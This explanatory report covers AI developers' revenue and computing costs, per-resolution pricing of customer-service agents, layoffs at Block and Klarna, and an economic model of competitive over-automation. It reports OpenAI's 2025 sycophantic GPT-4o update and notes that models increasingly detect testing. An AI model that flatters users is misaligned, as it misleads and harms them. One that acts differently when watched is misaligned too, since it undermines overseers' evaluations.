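# How AI companies' commercial incentives can conflict with safety and with jobs, and what governance can do about it

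## How AI companies earn money, and two conflicts this can create

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest. Both sell software that writes, programs and does long office tasks, and both plan to spend heavily on the computers that will train and run its successors. Such a company usually earns more when it releases a model sooner, and some of its largest markets are tasks that people are now paid to do. Economists, lawmakers and the companies' own employees disagree about how often these incentives lead a developer to compromise safety or workers' interests, and about the remedies, which range from taxes and state laws to unusual corporate structures.

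### Where the money comes from

The most familiar source of revenue is the subscription, a fixed monthly fee that a person or an employer pays for each user. Programmers and businesses more often pay by use. The developer counts tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and charges for each million of them. Large customers may contract to spend a minimum amount in exchange for cheaper tokens. Advertising is a newer source. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, whereas Anthropic is not building an advertising network, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Some sellers have also moved to outcome-based pricing, a charge for each finished piece of work, such as a resolved customer query.

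A flat subscription brings in the same sum whether the user asks one question or a hundred, so the company mainly needs the user to like the product enough to renew. Advertisers pay for users' attention. When customers pay by use, the company earns more with every task they give the model, and this is now Anthropic's main business. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying this way. Much of the growth comes from agents, programs in which a model works through many steps by itself and uses tokens at each one. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the resulting revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual". OpenAI first grew through consumer subscriptions, but business customers supplied more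 than half of its revenue by the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026).

The figures below cover July to September 2026, except for the last row. The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The Anthropic figures come from the company's filings for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

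| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $10bn | $16.96bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Future computing and infrastructure | about $856bn, projected for 2026–2030 | about $895.4bn, committed over roughly two decades |

The revenue gap is probably narrower than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. The profit gap is harder to attribute to accounting differences, since on the adjusted measure OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in.

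### Computing bills and the cost of waiting

Computing is the main expense, and most of that spending goes toward models that customers cannot yet buy. In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on capacity bought at short notice, which it told investors cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year deals. This is why it signs long contracts. The $895.4 billion that Rijo found in the November filing equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

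Customers have not committed to spending on that scale. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue remaining. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." But it does have money to fall back on. Nolan puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion at the end of September, and the November listing on Nasdaq raised a record $81.3 billion more, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

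OpenAI's $856 billion is a projection from a July presentation, not a debt. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, worked instead from the deals OpenAI has disclosed, which include about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. He estimates that these deals imply $614 billion of spending by 2030 if every project runs to schedule (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). Payments fall due as data centres open, so construction delays would postpone them. OpenAI's plan assumes that revenue will climb from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged for two months, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

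All this makes delaying a new model expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). A six-month delay would lose Anthropic the sales from customers who switched to a rival's newer model, but not the full 80%, since many would keep using the older one. Rivals are also cutting prices. OpenAI regained momentum in 2026 partly through "aggressive price cuts", according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

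### When the harm falls on others

Safety work takes time and sometimes limits what a product may do. The company pays for the delay or the lost feature, but much of the harm that the work prevents would have fallen on outsiders, such as the target of a cyberattack who never bought the model used to plan it. Economists call such harm an externality, meaning that it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it and who receive no compensation.

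Suppose a developer could spend one more month testing a model. The delay would cost it $20 million in profit but remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $50 million. Testing would therefore be worthwhile for society as a whole. But if lawsuits and lost customers would bring only a tenth of the harm back to the developer, testing would save it only $5 million, so it would release the model immediately. The other $45 million of expected harm falls on others and is the externality. Legal liability works by raising the developer's share of the harm, and in this example the developer would choose to test if it expected to bear more than 40%.

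In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of the cause. Developers refine a model by scoring its answers with reward signals and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked helpful, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

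Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who received it in a trial liked it. Some of the company's expert testers, who try out models by hand, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and no test in OpenAI's release process measured it. OpenAI released the version because of the good test and trial results, and later called that the wrong decision.

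The release reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough of the model's behaviour to change the instructions it receives before each conversation, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It then said it would test for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good.

OpenAI's account mentions no sales target or deadline, so the episode is poor evidence that anyone traded safety for revenue. Thumbs-up ratings aren't payments, but they measure user approval, which is close to what a subscription business needs. Here they influenced the model's training, and user approval was then the deciding factor in its release. Much of the harm fell on users, who were able to complain to OpenAI and did so loudly. People who are harmed by a model but don't use it have no such channel to the company.

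### When the saving is somebody's wage

The second conflict concerns displacement, the loss of paid work because a machine now does the task. If a business buys an AI system to do what an employee did, the system's value to that business is largely the wage it no longer pays, and the seller can charge up to that amount. No buyer wants a model's accident risk, but many buy one to save on salaries, and the workers it replaces have no say in the sale.

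When an AI system replaces a worker, the employer saves the wage the worker loses, and may pass part of that saving on to customers through lower prices. The lost wage alone therefore doesn't necessarily make society as a whole poorer. The extra harm comes from months without work, skills that no longer earn anything, unemployment benefits that taxpayers fund, and lost business for shops where the worker spent money. Neither the buyer nor the seller of the AI system bears most of this harm.

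Better engineering helps prevent accidents by reducing a model's mistakes, but it may also worsen job displacement, because a more reliable model can more easily replace the person who used to check the work.

### How far the market corrects itself

It is reasonable to argue that both conflicts are smaller than they sound. Businesses pay for reliability. A bank will not keep a model that leaks its records, and Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, which gives the company a reason to be careful as well as a reason to hurry. Accidents can also ruin a business when the person harmed is not a customer. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Delaying a release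 can harm people too. In the example above, if the extra month of testing also deprived users of more than $30 million in benefits, early release would be the better choice for everyone taken together.

AI can also make workers more valuable. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more queries an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. An employer seeing this might keep its staff and serve more customers.

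These arguments are strongest when the harm is visible, happens soon and can be traced to one company. Cruise suffered losses because a state agency had the power to take away its permits, so regulation mattered as much as the market. The arguments are weakest for rare disasters, because a company can lose no more than it owns, however large the damage. The fact that a tool helps novice workers this year is also little evidence of what their employer will do when a later version can do the work without them.

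The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review guided by over 100 experts, points to further market failures, where private bargains leave people worse off than they need be. Developers have an incentive to keep important information to themselves, so buyers and governments cannot easily tell a careful company from a careless one. The pace of development can also push companies to put speed ahead of risk management. In race models, this pressure can affect even a company that fears the danger. Testing before release might have given buyers and governments the missing information, but it has become harder because AI models more often detect that they are being tested.

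Companies have responded mostly with voluntary measures. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Some of the measures have changed behaviour. For example, several developers added safeguards to new models that year after they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But evidence on how well such measures work remains limited, and few outsiders can see whether a company follows its framework when a release is at stake.

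### What the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance

Company law offers another possible counterweight. Directors of an ordinary corporation in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. They may spend money on safety, but must be able to connect that spending to the stockholders' long-term interest. OpenAI and Anthropic are both now public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a wider duty.

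Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three things that its directors must balance under Delaware law: the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, which is building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The statute doesn't set weights for these interests. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board can therefore delay a release at the stockholders' expense, but it has nearly as much freedom to go ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argued that even the wording of the prospectus favours investors, and that Anthropic played down both the danger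 of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety.

Only stockholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares can sue to enforce the balance. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough if that is less than 2%. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the 2% threshold applies, and that stake would cost $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation that The Straits Times reported for its latest funding round. Anthropic is listed, so $2 million worth is enough there. Other people whose interests the directors must weigh, such as someone injured by a model or a worker who loses a job to it, cannot sue under these provisions without first buying enough shares. Someone injured by a model can still sue for damages.

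## Customer-service agents sold by the resolved case

In customer service, a seller of AI can earn money directly from displacing workers. An AI agent reads a customer's question, looks up the account, writes a reply and can often change an order or book an appointment. If that settles the matter, no employee has to open the query. Well-known examples are Fin (from the company formerly called Intercom), Salesforce's Agentforce and Zendesk's AI agents. All three companies now offer outcome-based pricing.

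### Why sellers moved away from charging per user

Software companies traditionally sold support software by the seat, charging a monthly fee for each employee who used it, so they earned more when a client hired more support staff. A good AI agent lets the client employ fewer support staff and therefore buy fewer seats. Stripe, the payments company that handles Fin's billing, gives the example of a client with 1,000 support employees that might eventually need only 200. At $100 a seat, the seller's monthly income from that client would fall from $100,000 to $20,000.

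When Intercom launched Fin in 2023, customers hesitated to pay for something that might fail, according to Aisling O'Reilly, the company's head of pricing. Charging for every conversation would have covered the seller's computing costs but left customers paying for failed answers. A fee for each resolved query moves that risk to the seller, which still has to pay for the computing behind a failed answer. It also gives the seller a reason to raise the resolution rate, which O'Reilly told Stripe is now the whole company's focus. A higher rate means that fewer queries reach a person.

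Zendesk (2024) announced its own per-resolution pricing in August of that year, and Salesforce introduced a version in July 2026. Such pricing is still far from standard. Futurum Group's *Salesforce's Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* cites a survey of 830 software decision makers from the first half of 2026, in which 18.7% of enterprises used outcome-based pricing. The agents themselves have spread faster, with their use in customer service rising from 39% in 2025 to 66% in 2026, according to a Salesforce survey reported in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*.

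### What counts as resolved, and what it costs

Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent* lists a price of $0.99 per outcome, with a minimum of 50 outcomes a month. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per resolution. *Zendesk Add-Ons*, a listing on Amazon's business software store, AWS Marketplace, shows $1.50. Zendesk's 2024 price table ranged from $1.50 for small advance purchases to $1.00 for large ones, with $2 for any use beyond what the client had bought. In May 2026 Zendesk introduced a system with several tiers of resolution, and it refers customers to its sales team for prices.

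The bill depends on who decides that a query is resolved. Fin counts a resolution when the customer asks for no further help after its last answer, so a customer who gives up in frustration can count as a success. Zendesk waits 72 hours, then uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the answer was satisfactory. It doesn't deduct conversations that fail this check from the client's allowance. This test is stricter, but the seller runs the model that applies it. Salesforce doesn't charge if the customer gives negative feedback or asks for a person.

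### A firm with 100,000 queries a month

Suppose a firm receives 100,000 queries a month. Each takes 12 minutes of an employee's paid time, and an hour costs the firm $30 in wages, benefits and supervision. Each query therefore costs $6. The month's queries cost $600,000 and take 20,000 hours, which is full-time work for 125 people at 160 hours each.

The firm then buys an AI agent that resolves 70% of the queries. Salesforce reports this rate for its own agent, Agentforce, across the 4.3 million inquiries it has handled on the company's help site. Fin's maker claims an average of 76% for its product (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*).

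At 70%, the agent removes 14,000 hours of work a month, equivalent to about 88 full-time jobs and $420,000 in labour costs. The price determines how the buyer and seller divide that saving.

| Price per resolved query | Seller's monthly revenue | Buyer's monthly saving |
|---|---|---|
| $0.99 (Fin) | $69,300 | $350,700 |
| $1.50 (Zendesk's marketplace listing) | $105,000 | $315,000 |
| $2.00 (Salesforce) | $140,000 | $280,000 |
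| $6.00 (cost of an employee's answer) | $420,000 | $0 |

A real buyer would probably save less, because AI agents tend to resolve the easy queries and leave the hard ones. If the resolved queries would have taken an employee 9 minutes each and the others take 19, which keeps the average at 12, the agent removes 10,500 hours of work instead of 14,000, or about 66 jobs instead of 88. At Fin's price, the buyer then saves $245,700. Some of the resolved queries would also never have reached an employee, because the customer would have found the answer on a help page.

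### How wages cap the price and competition lowers it

A buyer trying to cut costs won't pay more for an AI answer than for an employee's. In the example, that caps the price at $6 for an average query and $4.50 for one that takes nine minutes. The cap is much lower where labour is cheap. If the firm used an outsourcing company abroad at $8 an hour, a nine-minute query would cost $1.20. It would have no reason to pay Salesforce's $2, and Fin's $0.99 would save it only 21 cents.

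Sellers encourage customers to compare the price of AI agents with workers' pay. Salesforce has explained its prices by noting that a lawyer might charge $300 an hour and a neighbour's teenager $30 to mow the lawn. Zendesk's product president, Shashi Upadhyay, urged customers to think of AI agents as "a unit of labor", according to TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes*.

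If only one company had an agent that worked, it could charge close to the ceiling. When several do, they can undercut each other to win clients, and prices fall toward the cost of running the agent. Salesforce's prices have moved in this direction. It first charged $2 for every conversation, resolved or not, which at a 70% success rate comes to $2.86 per resolved query. Charging $2 only for resolved queries is a 30% cut. In May 2025 it also began offering to charge $0.10 per action (Salesforce, 2025). A customer's question about a late order takes two actions, so it costs the client $0.20.

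Mergers could slow the decline. Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion and completed the purchase on 10 September, so it now owns both the $0.99 product and the $2 product. Zendesk and start-ups such as Sierra and Decagon remain rivals.

When agents get cheaper, the buyer keeps more of the saved wages, but this doesn't help the employee whose work has gone. A lower price also makes it worthwhile to replace lower-paid workers, so competition between sellers can spread displacement to places where a $2 agent would not have saved money.

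### Why investors count wages

At $100 a seat, the firm in the example would spend $12,500 a month on software for its 125 support employees, compared with $600,000 on the employees themselves. An investor who thinks of an AI agent as labour rather than software therefore sees a market 48 times as large. *Outcome-Based Pricing Shrinks Support Teams*, a note from the investment-research firm Sacra, calls spending on support staff and outsourcing "a much larger pool" than spending on seats. Sonya Huang and Pat Grady of the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital argue more generally in *Generative AI's Act o1* (2024) that AI companies can sell finished work and so compete for a services market worth trillions of dollars.

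This way of counting shows how much buyers could save, but it overstates what sellers will earn. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 2.8 million people worked as customer service representatives in the United States in 2024, at median pay of about $43,000, for a total wage bill of roughly $120 billion. In the example, however, Fin's fee is only about 12% of what the firm used to spend on staff. The same share of the national wage bill would be about $14 billion. Sacra's own estimates in *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* are $10 to $15 for a query handled by a person and $0.99 to $1.50 for one resolved by AI, which would similarly give the seller about a tenth of the labour cost.

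Even so, the $69,300 charge for Fin is more than five times what the firm would have spent on seats. A seller can therefore leave the buyer most of the saving and still earn far more than it did by selling software for human staff.

### Salesforce and Klarna

Salesforce used Agentforce in its own support department before selling it widely. In a podcast interview released around the start of September 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed "less heads". The company said it had moved hundreds of the employees into sales and other departments and no longer needed to fill support jobs as people left, though news outlets reported the cut as 4,000 layoffs. It didn't publish a full count of how many employees were dismissed, how many left and how many changed jobs.

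Benioff also had a product to sell, and a dramatic cut is good advertising for it. The explanation is still plausible, since an agent that resolves most routine queries should reduce the need for staff. In the same interview, he described a use of AI that replaced nobody. Salesforce had failed to call back more than 100 million potential customers over 26 years because it had too few people, and an AI agent was now contacting such leads.

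Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is often cited as a firm that replaced people with AI and then regretted it. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees, cut the average time to settle a query from 11 minutes to under 2, and would add $40 million to profit that year. The 700 was an estimate of workload, and much of that work had belonged to outsourcing companies, so it doesn't measure how many people lost their jobs.

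In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely, on flexible hours, starting with a very small pilot, so that anyone who wanted to speak to a person could. But it kept its AI assistant. In November 2025 Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700, and had saved the company $60 million.

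Klarna's experience therefore suggests that a company can misjudge quality when savings appear at once and customers' dissatisfaction builds slowly. It is only weak evidence that AI agents fail at customer service. Charging per resolution wouldn't necessarily prevent such a misjudgment, because a case can still count as resolved when the customer accepts a poor answer and leaves.

### Do these products assist workers or replace them?

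The companies that sell AI agents also sell assistants that suggest replies and look up information for human staff, who stay in charge. They charge for these assistants by the user. Fin's costs $35 a month and Zendesk's $600 a year, while Salesforce charges $125 a month for a package that includes other AI tools and unlimited use by staff. The next table compares what each company would earn per month from the firm with 100,000 queries.

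| Seller | Assistant for all 125 employees | AI agent resolving 70,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | $4,375 | $69,300 |
| Zendesk | $6,250 | $105,000 |
| Salesforce | $15,625 | $140,000 |

At list prices, an agent that replaces employees brings in roughly 9 to 17 times as much revenue as an assistant that helps them. The gap in profit is probably smaller, because an agent that handles whole conversations needs more computing. But the seller still has a strong reason to assign its engineers to the agent, and the more queries the agent resolves, the fewer employees there are who might need an assistant.

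The rules for handing a query to a person also affect sellers' incentives. If Zendesk's agent identifies the customer and collects the details before an employee solves the problem, the client pays nothing for that help. This benefits the client but gives Zendesk little direct reward for improving such cooperation. It could also tempt a seller to make it hard for customers to reach a person. Fin charges for some handoffs, taking $0.99 when its agent completes a procedure that the client designed to end with an employee.

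Buyers would want to save on wages under any pricing scheme, so the scheme probably affects their decisions less than it affects the seller's. Sellers that charged by the seat had a financial interest in their clients keeping large support teams, and outcome-based pricing removes that interest. It also gives buyers a product whose maker loses money on bad answers, which is an advantage over paying for an agent's activity regardless of results.

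The best evidence on AI assistance comes from a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which an AI assistant raised the number of queries support workers resolved per hour by about 15%. The employer introduced the tool to different workers at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it. New workers also became less likely to quit. The most experienced workers gained only a little speed, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. When the software went down, people who had used it still performed better than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from its advice.

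These benefits are substantial, but the study did not test how many workers an employer would keep. The number of queries depends mainly on how many customers a firm has and how often something goes wrong. If the firm with 100,000 queries gave all its staff a tool that made them 15% faster, it would need about 2,600 fewer hours a month, or 16 fewer full-time employees. That is far fewer than the 66 to 88 jobs the AI agent removes. An assistant clearly protects jobs only if the firm uses the spare time to do more, such as answering customers it used to keep waiting.

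Tools that assist workers can also make it easier to replace them. The tool in the study learned from past conversations and passed on the habits of the best workers to the newest. An autonomous agent can learn from the same conversations. According to Sacra, one of Fin's selling points is that it can send an uncertain case to an employee and then use the employee's answer to improve its future replies.

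Some buyers say AI agents have relieved their staff. PenFed Credit Union, a customer quoted in Salesforce's announcement, said Agentforce had "freed our team" to concentrate on members' needs, but gave no staff numbers. Zendesk has stressed seasonal demand, and one of its executives told Computer Weekly that retailers can never forecast how many human agents they will need for Black Friday or Christmas. An AI agent that handles such a rush may spare permanent employees from overtime, but it also does work that temporary staff would have been paid to do.

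### How far the frontier developers follow this model

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly charge by the token or by subscription, so they earn money whether or not an agent succeeds at its task. If each of the firm's 100,000 conversations used 30,000 tokens at an average of $3 per million, the developer of the underlying model would receive $9,000 a month, including payment for the 30,000 that ended unresolved. Fin would receive $69,300 for the resolved conversations and cover the cost of the failures. A frontier developer therefore still profits when its model replaces support staff, but the price it charges depends more on the amount of computing used than on the wages of the staff replaced.

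OpenAI may come to charge by outcome. In January 2026 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery and financial modelling, outcome-based pricing would emerge and let the company share in the value created. Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board in November 2023, is a co-founder of Sierra, which charges for resolved cases.

Frontier developers may have less to sell in customer service. Fin now runs on Apex, a model that Fin's maker built for support work, and Salesforce says Apex resolves more queries than the leading general-purpose models. A seller with its own model no longer has to give a frontier developer a share of the saved wages.

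## Layoffs at Block and the argument that competing firms automate too much

On 26 February 2026 Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would shrink from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Its gross profit had risen 17% in 2025 to $10.36 billion. The chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that a much smaller team with the company's AI tools could "do more and do it better". He predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. Block's shares jumped by almost 20% after the announcement.

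If Dorsey is right about other companies, each may save money while together they lay off many of one another's customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites Block at the start of its argument that competition can push firms to automate so much that it hurts even their own profits. In the paper's model, this happens although every firm foresees the consequences.

### What lay behind the cut at Block

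Dorsey dates the decision to December 2025, when he and other leaders tried new AI coding models over the holidays and found them much better than earlier ones. They then asked how few people Block needed to keep its services running, satisfy its regulators and meet the growth targets it had given investors. They went from that exercise to the layoffs in three weeks, according to Burleigh's *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (2026). The leaders kept some extra staff in case they had miscalculated, and Dorsey later admitted that they had. By mid-March Block had rehired about four people and told one of them that the layoff had been a clerical error, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026).

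Critics accused Dorsey of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for cuts that a company would have made anyway. Small (2026) pointed out in *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’* that Block had grown from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, and that its shares had fallen 40% since early 2025. Block had capped its headcount at 12,000 in November 2023, well before the tools that Dorsey credits. Dorsey conceded that Block hired too many people during the pandemic and that it built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, a mistake it corrected only in 2024. Three weeks before it announced the larger layoffs, Block was already cutting up to 10% of its staff for efficiency, according to Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*.

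Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, replied that critics should look at gross profit per employee. In *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), she put it at about $500,000 in 2019, $1 million in 2025 and a planned $2 million in 2026. The 2025 figure weakens the charge that Block was overstaffed. At the 2019 ratio, Block would have needed more than 20,000 employees to earn its 2025 gross profit, twice as many as it had. But lending can grow without many new staff, so the ratio can rise without AI. The 2026 target is weaker evidence of AI's effect, because cutting 40% of employees raises the ratio by two-thirds even if nobody works faster.

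Figures from after the cut are more informative. Block reported in its *Form 8-K* (2026) that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to its live software in mid-April as in January. If engineering shrank in line with the rest of the company, the total number of changes rose by about 50%. AI tools were making 15% of the changes with little human involvement beyond final approval. Block also reported fewer incidents after changes, so the extra speed had not obviously made its software less reliable. However, a count of changes doesn't measure their value, and most of the people who lost their jobs may not have been engineers. Current and former employees quoted in HRD's *Inside Block's major lay-off* insisted that AI could not do the lost jobs.

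Profits have risen too. Adjusted operating income reached $923 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 92% from a year earlier, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed almost all of the increase to lending. That probably understates the effect of the layoffs. Block expects them to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter, which is roughly half of the $443 million increase. But cutting payroll raises profit at first whether or not AI takes over the work.

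In November Block cut more jobs, in customer operations, risk operations and training content. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, citing Business Insider, reports that the company's message to staff mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI by name. Dorsey had justified the size of the February cut partly by saying that repeated rounds of layoffs destroy morale and trust. By December he was also explaining the February layoffs by a chain of command that slowed information, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026).

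AI was probably one real cause of the February cut. Block was planning a much smaller one when the new tools arrived, and its remaining engineers seem to produce more. Nobody can say how many of the 4,000 would have kept their jobs without AI. A former head of communications at the company, quoted in Futurism's *Block Bloat*, thought that "not even Block itself" knew.

### How the layoff trap works

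Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model doesn't depend on what happened at Block. It describes an industry of N identical firms, each with the same number of tasks. People do these tasks at a wage of w each, and a firm can give any share of them to AI at a cost of c each. Automating one task therefore saves:

s = w − c

A firm automates its easiest tasks first, so the cost of fitting AI into the business rises with each additional task. The parameter k determines how steeply it rises.

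The worker who did the task loses the wage. A new job or benefits replace a fraction η (eta) of it. Workers spend a fraction λ (lambda) of their income on the industry's own product, so each displaced worker now spends less on it by:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Every firm produces the same amount and sells at the same price, so the firms share the industry's revenue equally. A firm that automates one more task keeps the whole saving, s, but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. Its rivals bear the rest, which is an externality.

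Suppose a firm has automated a share α (alpha) of its tasks. Automating slightly more saves it s, costs it ℓ/N in sales and costs it kα in integration. It continues until the saving no longer exceeds the two costs, which happens when s − ℓ/N − kα = 0. Solving for α gives the competitive rate:

(s − ℓ/N)/k

If all the firms moved together, each would lose the full ℓ for every task it automated, because its rivals would be automating too. The rate that maximises their combined profit is therefore lower:

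(s − ℓ)/k

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the gap:

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

The competitive rate of automation doesn't depend on what a firm's rivals do. Their decisions lower the firm's revenue by an amount it can't influence, so its best choice is the same whether or not they hold back.

### An example with five firms

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use illustrative values that they did not estimate from data. The wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so each automated task saves 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the industry's product (λ = 0.5), and displaced workers recover 30% of their pay (η = 0.3), so each displaced worker spends 0.35 less on that product. The parameter k is 1.

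With five firms, each bears 0.07 of the 0.35, so it automates 0.7 − 0.07, or 63% of its tasks. The rate that maximizes the firms' combined profit is 0.7 − 0.35, or 35%. At that rate, each firm's profit is higher than with no automation by about 0.061 per task, counting all its tasks, automated or not. At 63%, the gain is about 0.022, because the firms spend more on integration and lose more customer spending.

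A firm that understood all this would still automate 63%. If it alone stayed at 35% while the other four went to 63%, its profit would be 0.017 lower per task than if nobody had automated. If the other four stayed at 35% and it alone went to 63%, it would gain 0.100. Either way it does better at 63%, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma.

More competitors make the problem worse:

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gap from the jointly best rate | Profit gain per task |
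|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0 points | 0.061 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 17.5 points | 0.046 |
| 5 | 63% | 28 points | 0.022 |
| 20 | 68% | 33 points | 0.006 |
| Unlimited | 70% | 35 points | 0 |

A monopolist bears the whole loss of demand, so it stops automating at 35%. With an unlimited number of firms, competition eliminates the entire gain from automation.

If the cost of AI fell from 0.3 to 0.1, by contrast, the competitive automation rate would rise to 83% and the jointly best rate to 55%, leaving the gap at 28 points. In this model, the price cuts among sellers of AI agents would therefore displace more workers without increasing excess automation.

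### Six policies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies against this gap. The table applies their formulas to the five firms.

| Policy | Firms automate | Jointly best rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% | 28 points |
| Retraining that doubles recovered pay to 60% | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% | 28 points |
| Tax on capital income | 63% | 35% | 28 points |
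| Workers receive all profits | 58% | 35% | 23 points |
| Voluntary agreement among four of the five firms | 42% (members) | 35% | 7 points |
| Automation tax of 0.28 per task | 35% | 35% | 0 points |

Retraining narrows the gap because workers who find good new jobs keep spending. It also raises both automation rates, since displacement does less damage. If displaced workers recovered their full pay, the gap would vanish, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. So the claim that retraining can't solve the problem depends on evidence about how displaced workers have fared, because retraining can succeed under the equations.

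A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, with or without a job. It supports spending and protects people from poverty, but a firm receives the extra sales however much it automates, so its best choice stays the same. Payments that go only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance or severance, do narrow the gap because they raise η. Block's February package of 20 weeks' pay, plus a week for each year of service, is one such payment, but it is temporary.

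A tax on capital income takes the same fraction of a firm's profit at every level of automation, so it doesn't change which level is most profitable. If 63% automation brings the highest profit before a 30% tax, it also does after the tax. Governments could still use the revenue to help displaced workers, which would narrow the gap.

When firms share profits with workers, the workers spend part of the money on the industry's product. In the example, they spend only half of it there, so even giving them all the profits lowers the automation rate by less than five percentage points. No firm would share profits voluntarily either, because most of the extra sales would go to its rivals.

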